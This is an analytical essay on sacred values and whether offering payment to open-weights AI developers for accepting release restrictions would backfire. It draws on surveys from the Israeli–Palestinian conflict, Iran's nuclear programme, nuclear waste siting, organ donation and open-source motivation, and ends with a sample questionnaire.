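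Each participant then read one of three randomly assigned versions of a deal. The plain version offered peace in exchange for a painful compromise. The second added a material benefit. The third added a symbolic concession, in which the other side gave way on one of its own sacred values without making the deal worth more in practice. The researchers wrote two deals for each group.

| Group | Plain deal | Added benefit | Added symbolic concession |
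|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognizes the Palestinians' right to a state and apologizes for past wrongs |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
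| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognizes that the right of return is legitimate but admits no refugees | Israelis live in peace, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
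| Refugees | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognizes that the right of return is legitimate |

As an economist would expect, the added benefit made settlers and students who were not absolutists less angry about the deal and less supportive of violence against it. Absolutists who read the deal with the benefit felt more anger and disgust than those who read it without, and they were more supportive of violent opposition. Absolutist refugees reacted the same way, but they made up so much of the sample that there were only about a hundred other refugees to compare them with.

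The symbolic concession had a better effect on absolutists. It roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would feel joy at the news of a suicide attack. Among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence to about a quarter. The concession didn't make participants noticeably more confident that the deal would succeed, so greater confidence probably doesn't explain the change. The results were less consistent for violence than for anger. Ginges and colleagues report no fall in support for violence among the students, and the average fall among the settlers was borderline.

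The researchers used one-tailed tests, which detect a change only in the predicted direction. When the change goes that way, a one-tailed test gives half the p-value of the usual two-tailed test, so the evidence looks stronger. The finding about payment holds with either test. The p-values for support for violence were at most 0.0065, and doubling that gives 0.013, well under the usual threshold of 0.05. The borderline result for the settlers, at about 0.06, would look weaker on a two-tailed test.

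A more serious limitation is that the deals were hypothetical. No participant gave up a home or turned down any money, and answering a survey angrily had no consequences for them. The sums were also small for each person. Israel had about seven million people in 2007, so $1 billion a year would have come to roughly $140 each. The experiment can't show how an absolutist would respond to a life-changing offer. And because only the deals were randomly assigned, some other difference between absolutists and their neighbours, such as how closely they followed politics, might explain part of the contrast.

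### A recent technology that some people hold sacred

Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel to open weights than Jerusalem, which was holy long before the present conflict, because the programme is a modern technology that some Iranians have come to treat as sacred. For *Emerging sacred values* (2009), Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues surveyed 75 Iranians online, in English, by asking participants to forward the survey to people they knew. Eight of them (11%) were absolutists about the programme, and another 52% would accept stopping it if the benefits were great enough.

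Half of the participants read a deal in which Iran would end its nuclear programme and the United States would drastically reduce military aid to Israel. The other half read the same deal, except that the European Union would also pay Iran $40 billion. Because the subject was politically sensitive, the researchers asked participants to predict the Iranian people's reaction instead of giving their own.

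The absolutists predicted less support and more anger when the deal included the money, while everyone else predicted about the same reaction to both versions. The estimated effect on anger was 4.65 standard deviations, whereas researchers often call 0.8 a large effect. Such a large estimate is hard to take literally because it comes from eight people split between two versions of the deal. Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge the small sample but point out that a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. That is true, but for the same reason, small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect.

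In their next and much larger study, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues surveyed 1,418 Iranians about nuclear energy and another 579 about nuclear weapons, this time in Farsi. Slightly more than half lived in Iran. Absolutists made up 14% of the energy group and 13% of the weapons group. In the plain deal, both Iran and Israel would give up their programmes and hand their facilities to the United Nations. A second version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third threatened more sanctions if Iran refused.

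Participants reacted to the offer of money and the threat of sanctions in much the same way, so the researchers combined the two. In the energy group, absolutists who read about either approved of the deal less and expected more public anger than those who read the plain deal. The result is fairly solid for anger (two-tailed p = 0.013) but less so for approval, where the one-tailed p-value of 0.041 would be about 0.08 on the usual two-tailed test. Neither money nor sanctions made a difference to the other participants. Because the main results combine the two, they don't show how much of the backfire came from the money alone.

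Dehghani and colleagues found no backfire in the weapons group. They suggest that Iranians associated nuclear energy with sovereignty and national respect, while many of the country's religious leaders had declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden. But the weapons group had only 75 absolutists, compared with 193 in the energy group, so a real effect would have been harder to detect. When the researchers compared the two experiments directly, they found no clear difference in how strongly payment or sanctions backfired. Still, some people may call a value non-negotiable on a questionnaire but not become angrier when offered money for it.

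The Iranian studies suggest how a new technology can become sacred. Iran's government presented the nuclear dispute as a continuation of the country's struggle to nationalize its oil half a century earlier. Absolutists tended to be more religious and closer to the government than other participants. Defenders of open weights can also connect a new technology with an older cause, the free software movement, but no state repeats the message for them.

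Atran, Ginges and Douglas Medin co-wrote all three of these papers, so the evidence that offers of payment backfire over sacred political values comes largely from one circle of researchers. In his essay *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) repeats that offers of money tend to increase support for violence against a deal. He also replies to critics who call such values pseudo-sacred, pointing out that people in real wars sacrifice their lives and families for them. But those sacrifices don't show how fighters would react to an offer of payment, and they show even less about how programmers would.

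### A nuclear waste site in Switzerland

An older Swiss study found an even larger backfire, though it did not separate absolutists from other respondents. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee describe a survey of about 300 people who lived near a possible site for nuclear waste. About 51% said they would accept the site in their community. When the same people were asked to suppose that the Swiss parliament would compensate every resident, support fell to about 25%. The offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person each year. Almost nobody who refused changed their mind when offered more.

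Ginges and colleagues found that offering money in the West Bank and Gaza made people who already opposed a deal angrier about it. In Switzerland, the offer lost the support of people who had just agreed to take the waste for nothing. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that many residents had seen accepting the site as a civic duty, and that the payment weakened that motive.

The order of the questions may have exaggerated the fall. Residents who had just offered to help for free might not have wanted to tell an interviewer that they would now do it for money. The survey also asked about a site that did not yet exist, so residents could answer the first question generously without consequence.

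Newer evidence on nuclear waste is more favourable to payment. In a randomized choice experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022, *Nuclear waste in my backyard*) found that people were less willing to accept nuclear power if they might have to live near the waste. Some wanted the electricity but didn't want to live with the waste. Economic incentives reduced this free-riding, and the researchers concluded that such incentives might help overcome local resistance. The experiment measured something slightly different from the Swiss survey, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it makes it hard to treat the collapse in Swiss support as the normal response to compensation.

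### When payment works or does no harm

Much of the fear that money drives out good motives comes from writing about blood donation. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that unpaid donors supplied safer blood at a lower cost, and that giving blood was morally better than selling it. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) point out in *Incentivizing Blood Donation* that he did not predict that payment would reduce the amount of blood people gave, though many people credit him with that prediction.

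Niza and colleagues reviewed seven randomized studies with 93,328 participants, in which some people were offered cash, a gift, a lottery ticket or a medical test worth between $3 and $15. They could combine the results of five studies, and in those the odds of giving blood were 1.22 times as high with an incentive as without one. The plausible range was 0.91 to 1.63, which includes a small fall as well as a substantial rise. They conclude that the incentives did not work, but a more cautious reading is that the incentives had either no effect or a modest positive one, with no sign of a large backfire.

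The effect of a payment depends on its size and on the size of the sacrifice. Giving blood takes an hour and most people have no objection to it, so these results may not apply to a serious moral conflict. *A fair exchange*, which argues for compensating living kidney donors in England, makes a similar objection to comparing blood with kidneys.

Paying for kidneys is therefore a better test. Almost every country bans payment to kidney donors, and many people find the idea repugnant. In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) asked 2,666 Americans about legalizing it. Each person considered one randomly assembled system, in which the donor received either $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or in a form such as tax credits, from either a public agency or the patient. Participants then said whether they would support the system if it increased the number of transplants by various amounts.

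About 21% opposed payment however many transplants it made possible, while 46% supported it at every level. Another 18% moved from opposition to support when the increase was large enough. Support rose from 57% with no extra transplants to about 70% if every patient who needed a kidney could get one. There was also some evidence that the 21% who were firmly opposed were sincere. In a separate task, participants could gain or lose money depending on whether the researchers donated to a foundation that favours paying donors. Among the firm opponents, 21.4% agreed to the donation, compared with 42.9% of the others, and some gave up money by refusing.

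Raising the payment from $30,000 to $100,000 made no difference to support. Support was about 15 percentage points lower when the patient paid, mainly because people thought it unfair for wealth to decide who got a kidney. *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions* describes another experiment by the same three economists, in which the median participant would accept public payments if they increased the supply of kidneys by six percentage points, and payments by patients if they increased it by thirty.

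These participants were deciding whether donors should receive money. Nobody offered to pay the participants to change their own minds, so the survey does not directly test whether payment makes people refuse harder. Some of them were persuaded by the benefit of saving more lives, which is itself a moral aim. Similarly, an open-weights advocate may find a safety test easier to accept for the harm it prevents than for any grant that comes with it.

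Other research casts doubt on whether sacredness makes people more combative. In five studies for a doctoral dissertation, *Violation of Sacredness and Violence*, Chen (2017) asked people how far they would support a war after an enemy attacked either a sacred site or an ordinary one, such as a military base. Sacredness made no measurable difference, even in an Iranian sample. Chen tested reactions to attacks, not offers of payment, so the results don't contradict the findings about payment. But they suggest that the violent reactions in the West Bank and Gaza may have had more to do with the conflict there than with sacred values in general.

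### Why an offer might backfire

The simplest explanation is that people feel insulted, because an offer of money implies that the other side thinks their principles can be bought. *Blood donor incentives*, a review of the arguments about rewarding donors, cites work by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole on why people turn down profitable deals that offend their dignity.

The insult of being offered a bribe can't explain all of the results, though. In two of the deals in the West Bank and Gaza, the added benefit was a life without violence, which is hardly a bribe, and in the Iranian study a threat of sanctions did about as much harm as an offer of money. Ginges and colleagues think people follow a rule against weighing a sacred value on any material scale, so anything that draws attention to costs and benefits can provoke them. If so, a government could not solve the problem just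 by calling its payment a research grant. However, Tetlock observed that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it, which suggests that the wording matters.

Payment can also change the meaning of an act. A villager who accepts nuclear waste for $5,000 a year may seem to be selling the neighbourhood rather than helping the country. Blood donors who want to look generous have a similar problem. If this explanation is right, payment should put off people who would have agreed without it, as happened in Switzerland, whereas an insult could also make existing opponents angrier. The explanation could apply to AI developers who are not absolutists. Z.ai could present its two-week delay of GLM-5.3 as an act of responsibility. If a government had paid for the delay, other developers might have concluded that a delay was something to charge for.

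Payment may also make people suspicious. They may reason that nobody would add $40 billion to a good deal, so something must be wrong with it. In both Iranian studies, participants said how misleading the deal seemed, and the backfire remained after the researchers controlled for their answers. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee also found little sign that Swiss residents took compensation as a warning about the site's safety. A single survey question is a crude measure of suspicion, but the evidence so far favours the other explanations.

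Suspicion may well matter more than insult in the dispute over open weights. A closed AI company that pays an open developer to withhold a model is also removing a competitor, and a government that provides computing power can later threaten to withdraw it. Even a developer who holds nothing sacred could refuse either offer for business reasons. Suspicion is also easier to address than insult. Published terms and a guarantee of continued computing power might reassure a suspicious developer, but they would not satisfy somebody who objects to the exchange itself.

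The kidney survey might suggest that a neutral payer would help, but in the West Bank and Gaza experiments, money backfired among absolutists whether it came from the enemy or from an outside power. Ginges and colleagues did not vary the payer within the same deal, so they could not measure how much the payer mattered.

### How many absolutists does it take?

Most groups contain both absolutists and people who will trade, so a payment can gain support in one part of a group while losing it in another. The overall result depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of absolutists, g the number of percentage points of support that the payment gains among everyone else, and l the number of points it loses among absolutists. The change in total support is then:

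(1 − p) × g − p × l

The total falls when the second part is larger than the first, which happens when p is greater than g/(g + l).

Here is an example with invented numbers. A government wants 1,000 software developers to support safety testing before release, and it adds a grant of computing time to the proposal. The grant raises support by 10 points among ordinary developers and lowers it by 30 points among absolutists, so it reduces total support if absolutists make up more than 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, of the developers. With 200 absolutists, the government gains 80 supporters among the other 800 developers and loses 60 among the absolutists, for a net gain of 20. With 300 absolutists, it gains 70 and loses 90, for a net loss of 20.

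The same formula shows how much the share of absolutists matters in the groups researchers have surveyed. For illustration, the last column below assumes that a payment gains 10 points among non-absolutists.

| Group | Absolutists | Loss among absolutists that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palestinian refugees | About 80% | 2.5 points |
| Palestinian students | 54% | 9 points |
| Israeli settlers | 46% | 12 points |
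| Iranians, on nuclear energy | 14% | 61 points |

If absolutists were as small a minority among open-weights developers as among the Iranians, a payment that appealed to the majority could raise total support even if the absolutists reacted very badly. But the money did not sway the Iranians who were not absolutists. With no gain among the majority, any loss of support among absolutists lowers the total, however few they are. A negotiator should therefore check that the majority wants the benefit before worrying about the minority.

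If only 5% of absolutists support a proposal before anyone offers payment, the offer can reduce their support by at most 5 points. If it raises support among everyone else by 10 points, absolutists would have to make up more than two-thirds of the group before total support fell. In a simple vote, then, a backfire among committed opponents may lose very few votes, because most of them were going to vote no anyway.

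But counting votes leaves out what opponents do next. The absolutists in the West Bank and Gaza already opposed the deals, and the benefit made them angrier and more willing to support violence. Among software developers, the equivalent might be a public campaign, a resignation or a leak of the weights. Absolutists may also have more influence than ordinary developers, perhaps because they maintain important tools and write most of the articles on the subject. If each absolutist carries as much weight as ten ordinary developers, with the same gain of 10 points and loss of 5, the threshold drops from two-thirds to 10/(10 + 50), or about 17%.

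### Offering a developer a grant or a buyout

Nobody knows the values of p, g and l for open-weights developers. Most of them are used to being paid for their work, and their dispute is not violent like the one over Jerusalem, so any backfire would probably be milder than among the settlers and refugees. But members of some volunteer software projects have quarrelled over money, so we shouldn't assume payment is always harmless.

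A buyout, in which a government or a rival pays a developer to keep its weights private, carries the greatest risk. For anyone who holds openness sacred, it is a taboo trade-off. A company's managers might still accept it for commercial reasons. The difficulty would come from employees who had joined because the company was open and who might get none of the money. Even if most of them supported the deal, one angry employee with access to the weights could undo it by publishing a copy.

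A computing grant is easier to separate from the principle. The signatories of the July letter had already asked for this kind of help, so the offer alone should not offend them. The offer becomes more awkward if the government makes the grant a reward for accepting a release restriction. A grant that pays for the computers and staff for a safety test would probably offend less, because it compensates the developer for a cost and still lets it release the weights afterwards. The blood donation studies don't settle whether people react differently to compensation and reward, since Niza and colleagues counted both as incentives.

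Who pays deserves as much thought as the amount. The kidney survey results suggest that a public agency would meet less resistance than a private party that benefits from the deal. If Anthropic or OpenAI funded the grant, advocates could reasonably say that a closed company was paying to limit its competition. Threats are not an obvious alternative, since the Iranian absolutists reacted to sanctions much as they did to money. Bessent's talk of sanctions in July may have hardened the views of some open-weights supporters who had no connection to Moonshot.

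A government could test how developers would react to a grant before announcing it. It could survey them about a testing rule, mention the grant in a random half of the questionnaires, and ask everyone whether any benefit would justify giving up open release. Comparing the two halves would give rough estimates of p, g and l. The government should also ask what developers would do if the rule passed, since a few who would leak the weights could matter more than several hundred who would complain but comply.

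## Do open-weights advocates hold openness as a sacred value?

Some open-weights advocates probably do hold openness as a sacred value, but nobody knows how many. No published survey appears to ask AI or open source developers whether any benefit would justify giving up openness, the question psychologists use to identify absolutists. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), an interview study of 14 open language model projects, describes knowledge of why people build such models as largely anecdotal. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of why people write open source software, a survey of what AI researchers think they must publish, and recent work on people who object to AI on moral grounds. Advocates also explain their views at length in public, but their arguments are a poor guide to what they would refuse to trade.

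### Why people write open source software

The fullest survey of motives is more than 20 years old. Lakhani and Wolf (2005), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, surveyed 684 developers from 287 projects on SourceForge, a website for sharing code. Each developer chose up to three statements that best explained why they contributed to a project. About a third (33.1%) chose the belief that source code should be open. More developers said they needed the software themselves (58.7%) or found the code intellectually stimulating to write (44.9%). Only 11.3% said they disliked proprietary software and wanted to defeat it.

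Lakhani and Wolf also sorted the developers into four groups with similar motives. The group closest to principled advocates made up 19% of the sample. In that group, 64% believed that code should be open, and 83% felt obliged to contribute because they used open source software themselves. About a third of the group did the work for pay or on an employer's time with a supervisor's knowledge. Across the whole sample, paid developers were about as likely as volunteers to say that code should be open (30.6% against 34.8%), so earning money from open source doesn't seem to conflict with believing in it. But the survey covered only pay for writing open code, which is very different from being paid to close it.

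Later surveys differ on how common ideology is as a motive. According to the review *Women's Participation in Open Source Software* (2021), it was among the top reasons for joining a project in the 2000s, but only 11% of women and 11% of men gave it in the survey for *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021). The figure for women is very rough because it represents two of 18 respondents. In *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development* (2024), 53% of participants reported that ideology was a strong motive for their open source work, as did 61% of those from the code-sharing site GitHub.

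The way the question was asked may explain much of this difference. In the 2021 survey, respondents could give reasons in their own words before they saw a list, whereas in the 2024 survey everyone was asked to rate the statement "I contribute to open source due to ideology". People who wouldn't think to mention ideology may still agree when it is suggested. Respondents also meant different things by "ideology". Some believed that software should be free, while others wanted to do social good, and someone who wanted to do social good could support a release restriction that did more good than harm.

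None of these percentages estimates how many developers are absolutists, because the researchers asked why people contribute, not what they would refuse to give up. Someone who writes code mainly for fun may still find it unthinkable to make that code proprietary, while another developer may join a project out of conviction and leave it for a better salary. *Towards An Empirical Theory of Ideologies in the Open Source Software Movement* (2023) describes an earlier framework that comes a little closer, with a scale of "zealotry" that runs from people who see open source as a good way to build software to people who see it as a new way of life. But even people at the far end of that scale aren't necessarily absolutists, since some people would give up a way of life for enough money.

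Community pressure could matter as well as personal motives. In Lakhani and Wolf's survey, 83% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that the hacker (enthusiastic programmer) community was a primary source of their identity. If that community declares openness non-negotiable, a member who mostly enjoys the programming may still feel unable to endorse a restriction.

Researchers could also watch what developers do. *Motivation and Sorting of Human Capital in Open Innovation* (Belenzon and Schankerman, 2014) inferred developers' motives from the projects they joined and the code they contributed, and found that people with different motives sorted themselves into different kinds of project. A similar study of AI could check whether contributors leave when a model's licence becomes stricter. This would avoid relying on people who might exaggerate their principles, but some contributors might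 have left because they found a more convenient project.

The people who use open models are a much broader group than those who campaign for them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The obstacle they mentioned most often was the cost of computing, at 27%. For most of these developers, choosing a model seems to be a routine trade-off.

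### What AI researchers think they must publish

One study of AI researchers came closer to measuring support for absolute rules. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Most supported sharing every part of their research, but they differed on which parts researchers must always share. 84% said sharing was always necessary for a general description of the methods, but only 22% said so for the trained model, which includes the weights.

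The share of AI researchers who are absolutists about weights may be lower than one in five, because "every time" is weaker than "whatever the benefits of withholding it". People often endorse a general rule and then think of exceptions, as the participants in Baron and Leshner's experiments did. The researchers also answered when AI models were far weaker, so few would have been thinking of a model that could build cyberattack tools. But the sample covered AI researchers in general, and absolutists are presumably more common among people who campaign for open weights.

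The same survey found that 59% supported review before publication for work with some chance of causing harm. Most of these researchers saw no contradiction between open science and an occasional check, which is encouraging for anyone who wants developers to accept testing before release. The result is little evidence of who they think should do the checking, and they might object if a government could block the release.

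Two years later, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) described open-sourcing as "a deeply held professional and personal value" for many AI researchers and developers. This is plausible, given how much of their field grew out of shared code. But people often trade off deeply held values, for example when they accept a job that leaves less time for their family.

### Moral conviction about AI

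Psychologists have measured moral conviction about AI more directly, but among people who oppose the technology. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed them outright, and most of these opponents showed signs of a sacred value. They said that better consequences would not change their minds, paid little attention to how often AI was used in the way they opposed, and thought that use was wrong everywhere.

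The researchers later invited participants back for a task in which using AI could benefit them. Those who had moralized AI more strongly used it less, even though some had answered the original questions 573 days earlier. A one-standard-deviation increase in moralization was associated with a 42% drop in use. These participants were reluctant to use AI even when the benefit was real, which helps answer the objection that people may say evidence wouldn't change their minds because they don't believe AI could be safe and beneficial.

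The study shows that a technology can attract this kind of conviction within a few years of reaching the public, but not that open weights have done so. Most open-weights advocates are enthusiastic about AI, and their moral concern is about who controls it. Still, the researchers' questions would need only small changes to cover openness. It is also relevant here that the participants who moralized AI typically gave practical reasons for opposing it.

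### Four reasons for wanting open models

Nathan Lambert has helped build fully open models and writes about them. His slides for a guest lecture on AI safety at Harvard, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), list four reasons why people want open models: capitalism, scientific progress, preventing the concentration of power, and freedom. One way to tell how much each reason depends on evidence is to ask what would have to change for it to no longer apply.

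| Reason | Claim behind it | What would make it lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest | Open models protect investments or help sell other products | Closed models become more profitable |
| Science | Researchers need to study and build on models | Researchers get equally good access in another way |
| Preventing concentrated power | Nobody can trust a few organizations to control powerful AI | Reliable checks on those organizations, or evidence that open weights don't spread power |
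| Freedom | Nobody is entitled to control how others use the technology | No finding about costs and benefits |

Commercial reasons for openness are the ones that most obviously depend on the facts. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the company's decision to publish its Llama models by describing a flywheel in which wider use leads to improvements in Llama. That reason would no longer apply if wider use stopped leading to improvements.

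The argument against concentrated power is harder to classify because it can rest on a prediction or a principle. Some people fear that a company with exclusive control of powerful AI would abuse it. Others think no company should have that much control, even if it behaved perfectly. Good evidence that the company was well supervised might reassure the first group but not the second. A negotiator could find out which view an advocate holds by asking whether they would still object to a monopoly if the company were trustworthy.

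Showing that closed models are cheaper or safer doesn't refute the freedom argument, which never depended on price or safety. But someone can make this argument without being an absolutist. Many people who value freedom for its own sake still limit it to protect other things they value for their own sake, such as human life. They might refuse to accept a release restriction for any amount of money but accept one that prevented a massacre.

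### Arguments that evidence could answer

Most public arguments for open weights rest on testable claims. Lambert, whose interest is mainly scientific, believes openness supports education, long-term innovation and safety, and that the United States is losing its place in science by keeping so much AI research closed. EleutherAI, a grassroots research group that publishes models with their training code and data, has cited transparency, academic freedom and public benefit. Companies might be able to offer scientists transparency without publishing weights to everybody, if they gave outside researchers deep enough access. Academic freedom would be harder to satisfy that way, because companies could refuse access.

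Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because it hosts them, but it has not always treated release as automatic. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) cites it as a company that hesitated to release its own models openly, mostly because of concerns about misuse. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, also from 2023, counts it among the labs that had chosen to open-source large models. Both accounts could be right about different models, and together they suggest that Hugging Face weighed each release. Its defenders concluded from the attack of July 2026 that security teams need open models because closed ones may refuse to help them. That argument would be much weaker if closed companies offered vetted defenders a reliable service.

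Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, gave a practical reason for doubting restrictions in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). Replying to Amodei's warning that nobody can revoke access to published weights, he argued that a closed lab can cut off only its own customers, while dangerous users can turn to open models from developers outside Washington's reach. This is a strong objection to a purely American rule. It would be weaker if China adopted a similar rule, and it is weaker against a restriction on a model well ahead of every available alternative.

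Academic supporters of open models often adopt a cost-benefit test. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) identifies the key question as whether the benefits of release outweigh the additional risk compared with keeping a model closed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that this additional, or "marginal", risk is the right measure. Yet the 2024 paper opposes regulating the development of open models, on the grounds that regulation could suppress a fragile group of developers. It recommends voluntary safety practices instead, while accepting that some harm will be impossible to prevent. Its objection to regulation is a prediction, so a rule that small developers could easily follow could in principle change these supporters' minds.

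The usual academic case for open models is a cost-benefit case, and advocates and critics of open weights disagree mainly about the sizes of the costs and benefits. Critics sometimes describe advocates as more rigid than this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for example, calls for rigorous cost-benefit analysis in place of "an ideological commitment that weights should always be public". Some advocates may hold such a commitment.

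### Arguments from freedom

The clearest claims that do not depend on benefits come from the free software movement. The Free Software Foundation, founded in 1985, holds that users should control their own computing. Lambert calls this an ethical stance and contrasts it with the more pragmatic one of the Open Source Initiative, which since 1998 has promoted openness as a better way to build software. The foundation defines free software by four freedoms:

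- to run a program for any purpose
- to study and change it
- to redistribute copies
- to share modified versions

The freedom to run a program for any purpose includes purposes that almost everybody condemns. According to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), the Free Software Foundation opposes licence terms that forbid using software for torture. But even here it gives a practical reason, that nobody could enforce such a term. If enforcement were the only problem, better enforcement would remove the objection, but the principle that users may run a program for any purpose would still rule the term out.

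The four freedoms protect people who already have a copy of a program, but do not require a developer to publish it. Someone who holds only these freedoms sacred would object to a law against passing on copies of a model, but could accept a developer's decision not to release it.

The Open Source Initiative is less purely pragmatic than Lambert's contrast suggests. In September, it described four similar freedoms as the core tenets of the movement, then immediately cited an estimate that open source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users. Its *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) relies mostly on practical advantages, including lower costs, privacy and the ability to inspect a system, all of which could change. But Stack Overflow quotes the organization as acknowledging that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too". Here the organization accepts the harm in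 advance and keeps the rule anyway, which is much closer to how an absolutist reasons.

The organization also considers open weights alone incomplete, so an advocate who treats the four freedoms as sacred may already see today's open-weight models as a compromise. That advocate might care less about the next release of weights than a company whose products depend on it would.

Mozilla seems to care most about people controlling their own technology. Krikorian compares users of closed AI systems to farmers who bought tractors whose software the manufacturer still controlled. The introduction to Mozilla's report praises a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence designed to keep the recordings with the communities that supplied them. The licence is a restriction, but it appeals to Mozilla because it gives those communities control. This suggests that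 Mozilla does not value unrestricted release above everything else.

Some developers have defended openness when the likely harm was plain. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed people building an open source tool for deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another person's body. Most deepfakes online are pornography made without the consent of the women shown. Coraline Ada Ehmke, summarizing the study, reports that some developers appealed to "Freedom Zero", the freedom to run software for any purpose, and others to inevitability. The inevitability argument fails if the tool would not have existed without these developers, but no fact about deepfakes would refute the appeal to Freedom Zero. When a developer uses both arguments, an interviewer can't easily tell which one they would still defend if the other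 failed.

On this evidence, absolutists are probably a minority even among principled advocates. The absolutists seem more likely to treat the user's freedom as sacred than the release of every model's weights.

### The letter of July 24

The industry letter that Microsoft hosts is almost entirely about consequences. The signatories say that open weights make AI cheaper for startups and universities, increase competition, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and help defenders keep up with attackers. They add that more people can find and fix a model's flaws when anyone can examine it. Evidence could count against each of these claims. For example, researchers could compare how quickly developers fix flaws in open and closed models, and measure how long unsafe copies of open models stay in use after a fix.

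The wording also allows for limits on openness. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and they say that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. They object to "premature" restrictions, which implies that restrictions could be appropriate later. They want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms", a standard an absolutist would reject because no harm would justify limiting openness.

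The signatories' account of history leaves out the free software movement's ethics. The letter opens with the software pioneers of the 1980s, when the movement was making a moral case for users' rights. The signatories say only that these pioneers disputed the idea that companies had to tightly control their code for software to advance, and that they pushed for code that developers anywhere could study and improve. The word "freedom" does not appear, and the passage about control, which comes closest to the older argument, mostly concerns organizations that want to protect their data and investments.

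Most of the signatories are companies, and these are natural arguments for companies to make. Some groups with a stronger public mission also signed, including EleutherAI, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, as did Interconnects AI, which is the name of Lambert's newsletter. Krikorian said Mozilla agreed with the letter's spirit and substance despite being very different from many other signatories. A statement acceptable to both Mozilla and Palantir probably doesn't express the deepest convictions of either.

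Neither the Free Software Foundation nor the Open Source Initiative is on the list of signatories. Their absence is weak evidence that they found the letter unprincipled, since the organizers may never have asked them to sign. In September, the Open Source Initiative agreed with the signatories about access and competition but argued that open weights alone did not go far enough.

### Why public arguments reveal so little

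People who hold a principle sacred have good reason to argue for it in practical terms, because officials worry about jobs and security and may ignore someone who talks only about the ethics of software. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, an op-ed for a general audience, Lambert and Xu (2026) based their case on education, competition and innovation, and conceded that the security effects of open models were worth monitoring. In the October lecture, Lambert gave more personal reasons for building open models. They had offered a career path to someone who was not an AI insider, and sharing the benefits of AI widely "feels right". A reader of the op-ed alone would have missed both the self-interested reason and the moral one.

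Advocates who hold openness sacred may give practical arguments for it without intending them as a tactic. The people who moralized AI in the American surveys usually justified themselves in practical terms, perhaps because those reasons came to mind more easily or seemed more respectable. An open-weights advocate could likewise sincerely believe that openness improves security and still be ready to defend it if it didn't. One sign would be an advocate who drops a disproved argument, immediately finds another and never becomes less certain, though people with several good reasons also keep their conclusion when one fails.

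Moral language is unreliable evidence too. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* notes that senior officials at Meta said sharing models was useful for humanity. Zuckerberg also described the benefits to Meta. Meta's leaders may have believed both, but the business explanation is the better guide to what Meta would do if openness stopped benefiting the company. An organization's public position can also hide disagreement among its staff, some of whom may have joined because of a principle that its managers see as a marketing advantage.

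A listener can learn little from an advocate's choice of argument, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that 20 of every 100 advocates are absolutists, and that 16 of them and 72 of the other 80 make practical arguments in public. Absolutists are then 16 of the 88 people making practical arguments, or about 18%, so hearing such an argument barely changes the original estimate of 20%. Now suppose that 12 of the absolutists and 24 of the others appeal to freedom. That appeal is a more useful clue, since a third of the people who make it are absolutists, but the other two-thirds would still be willing to trade openness for other things.

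### A questionnaire for developers

Researchers could ask developers the missing question. The questionnaire below is an untested illustration, adapted from Lim and Baron's survey and other studies of sacred values. It covers one specific rule because people may react very differently to a permanent ban than to a two-week delay. The rule is: "A government forbids developers to publish the weights of any AI model that fails a safety test."

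| Question | Answer that would suggest an absolutist |
|---|---|
| 1. Which is closest to your view? (a) I do not oppose this rule. (b) I oppose it but would accept it for a great enough benefit. (c) I would not accept it, however great the benefit. | (c) |
| 2. If the government also gave free computing power to open-model projects, would you be more willing to accept the rule, less willing, or neither? | Less willing, or neither |
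| 3. If you were certain that the rule would prevent a deadly attack on hospitals, would you accept it? | No |
| 4. Would the rule be wrong even in a country where almost everyone approved of it? | Yes |
| 5. If the rule were certain to pass anyway, would it be wrong for you to help write it? | Yes |
| 6. Is blocking one model about as bad as blocking a hundred? | Yes |
| 7. How angry does the rule make you, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely)? | A high number |
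| 8. Can you describe any situation that would justify the rule? | No |
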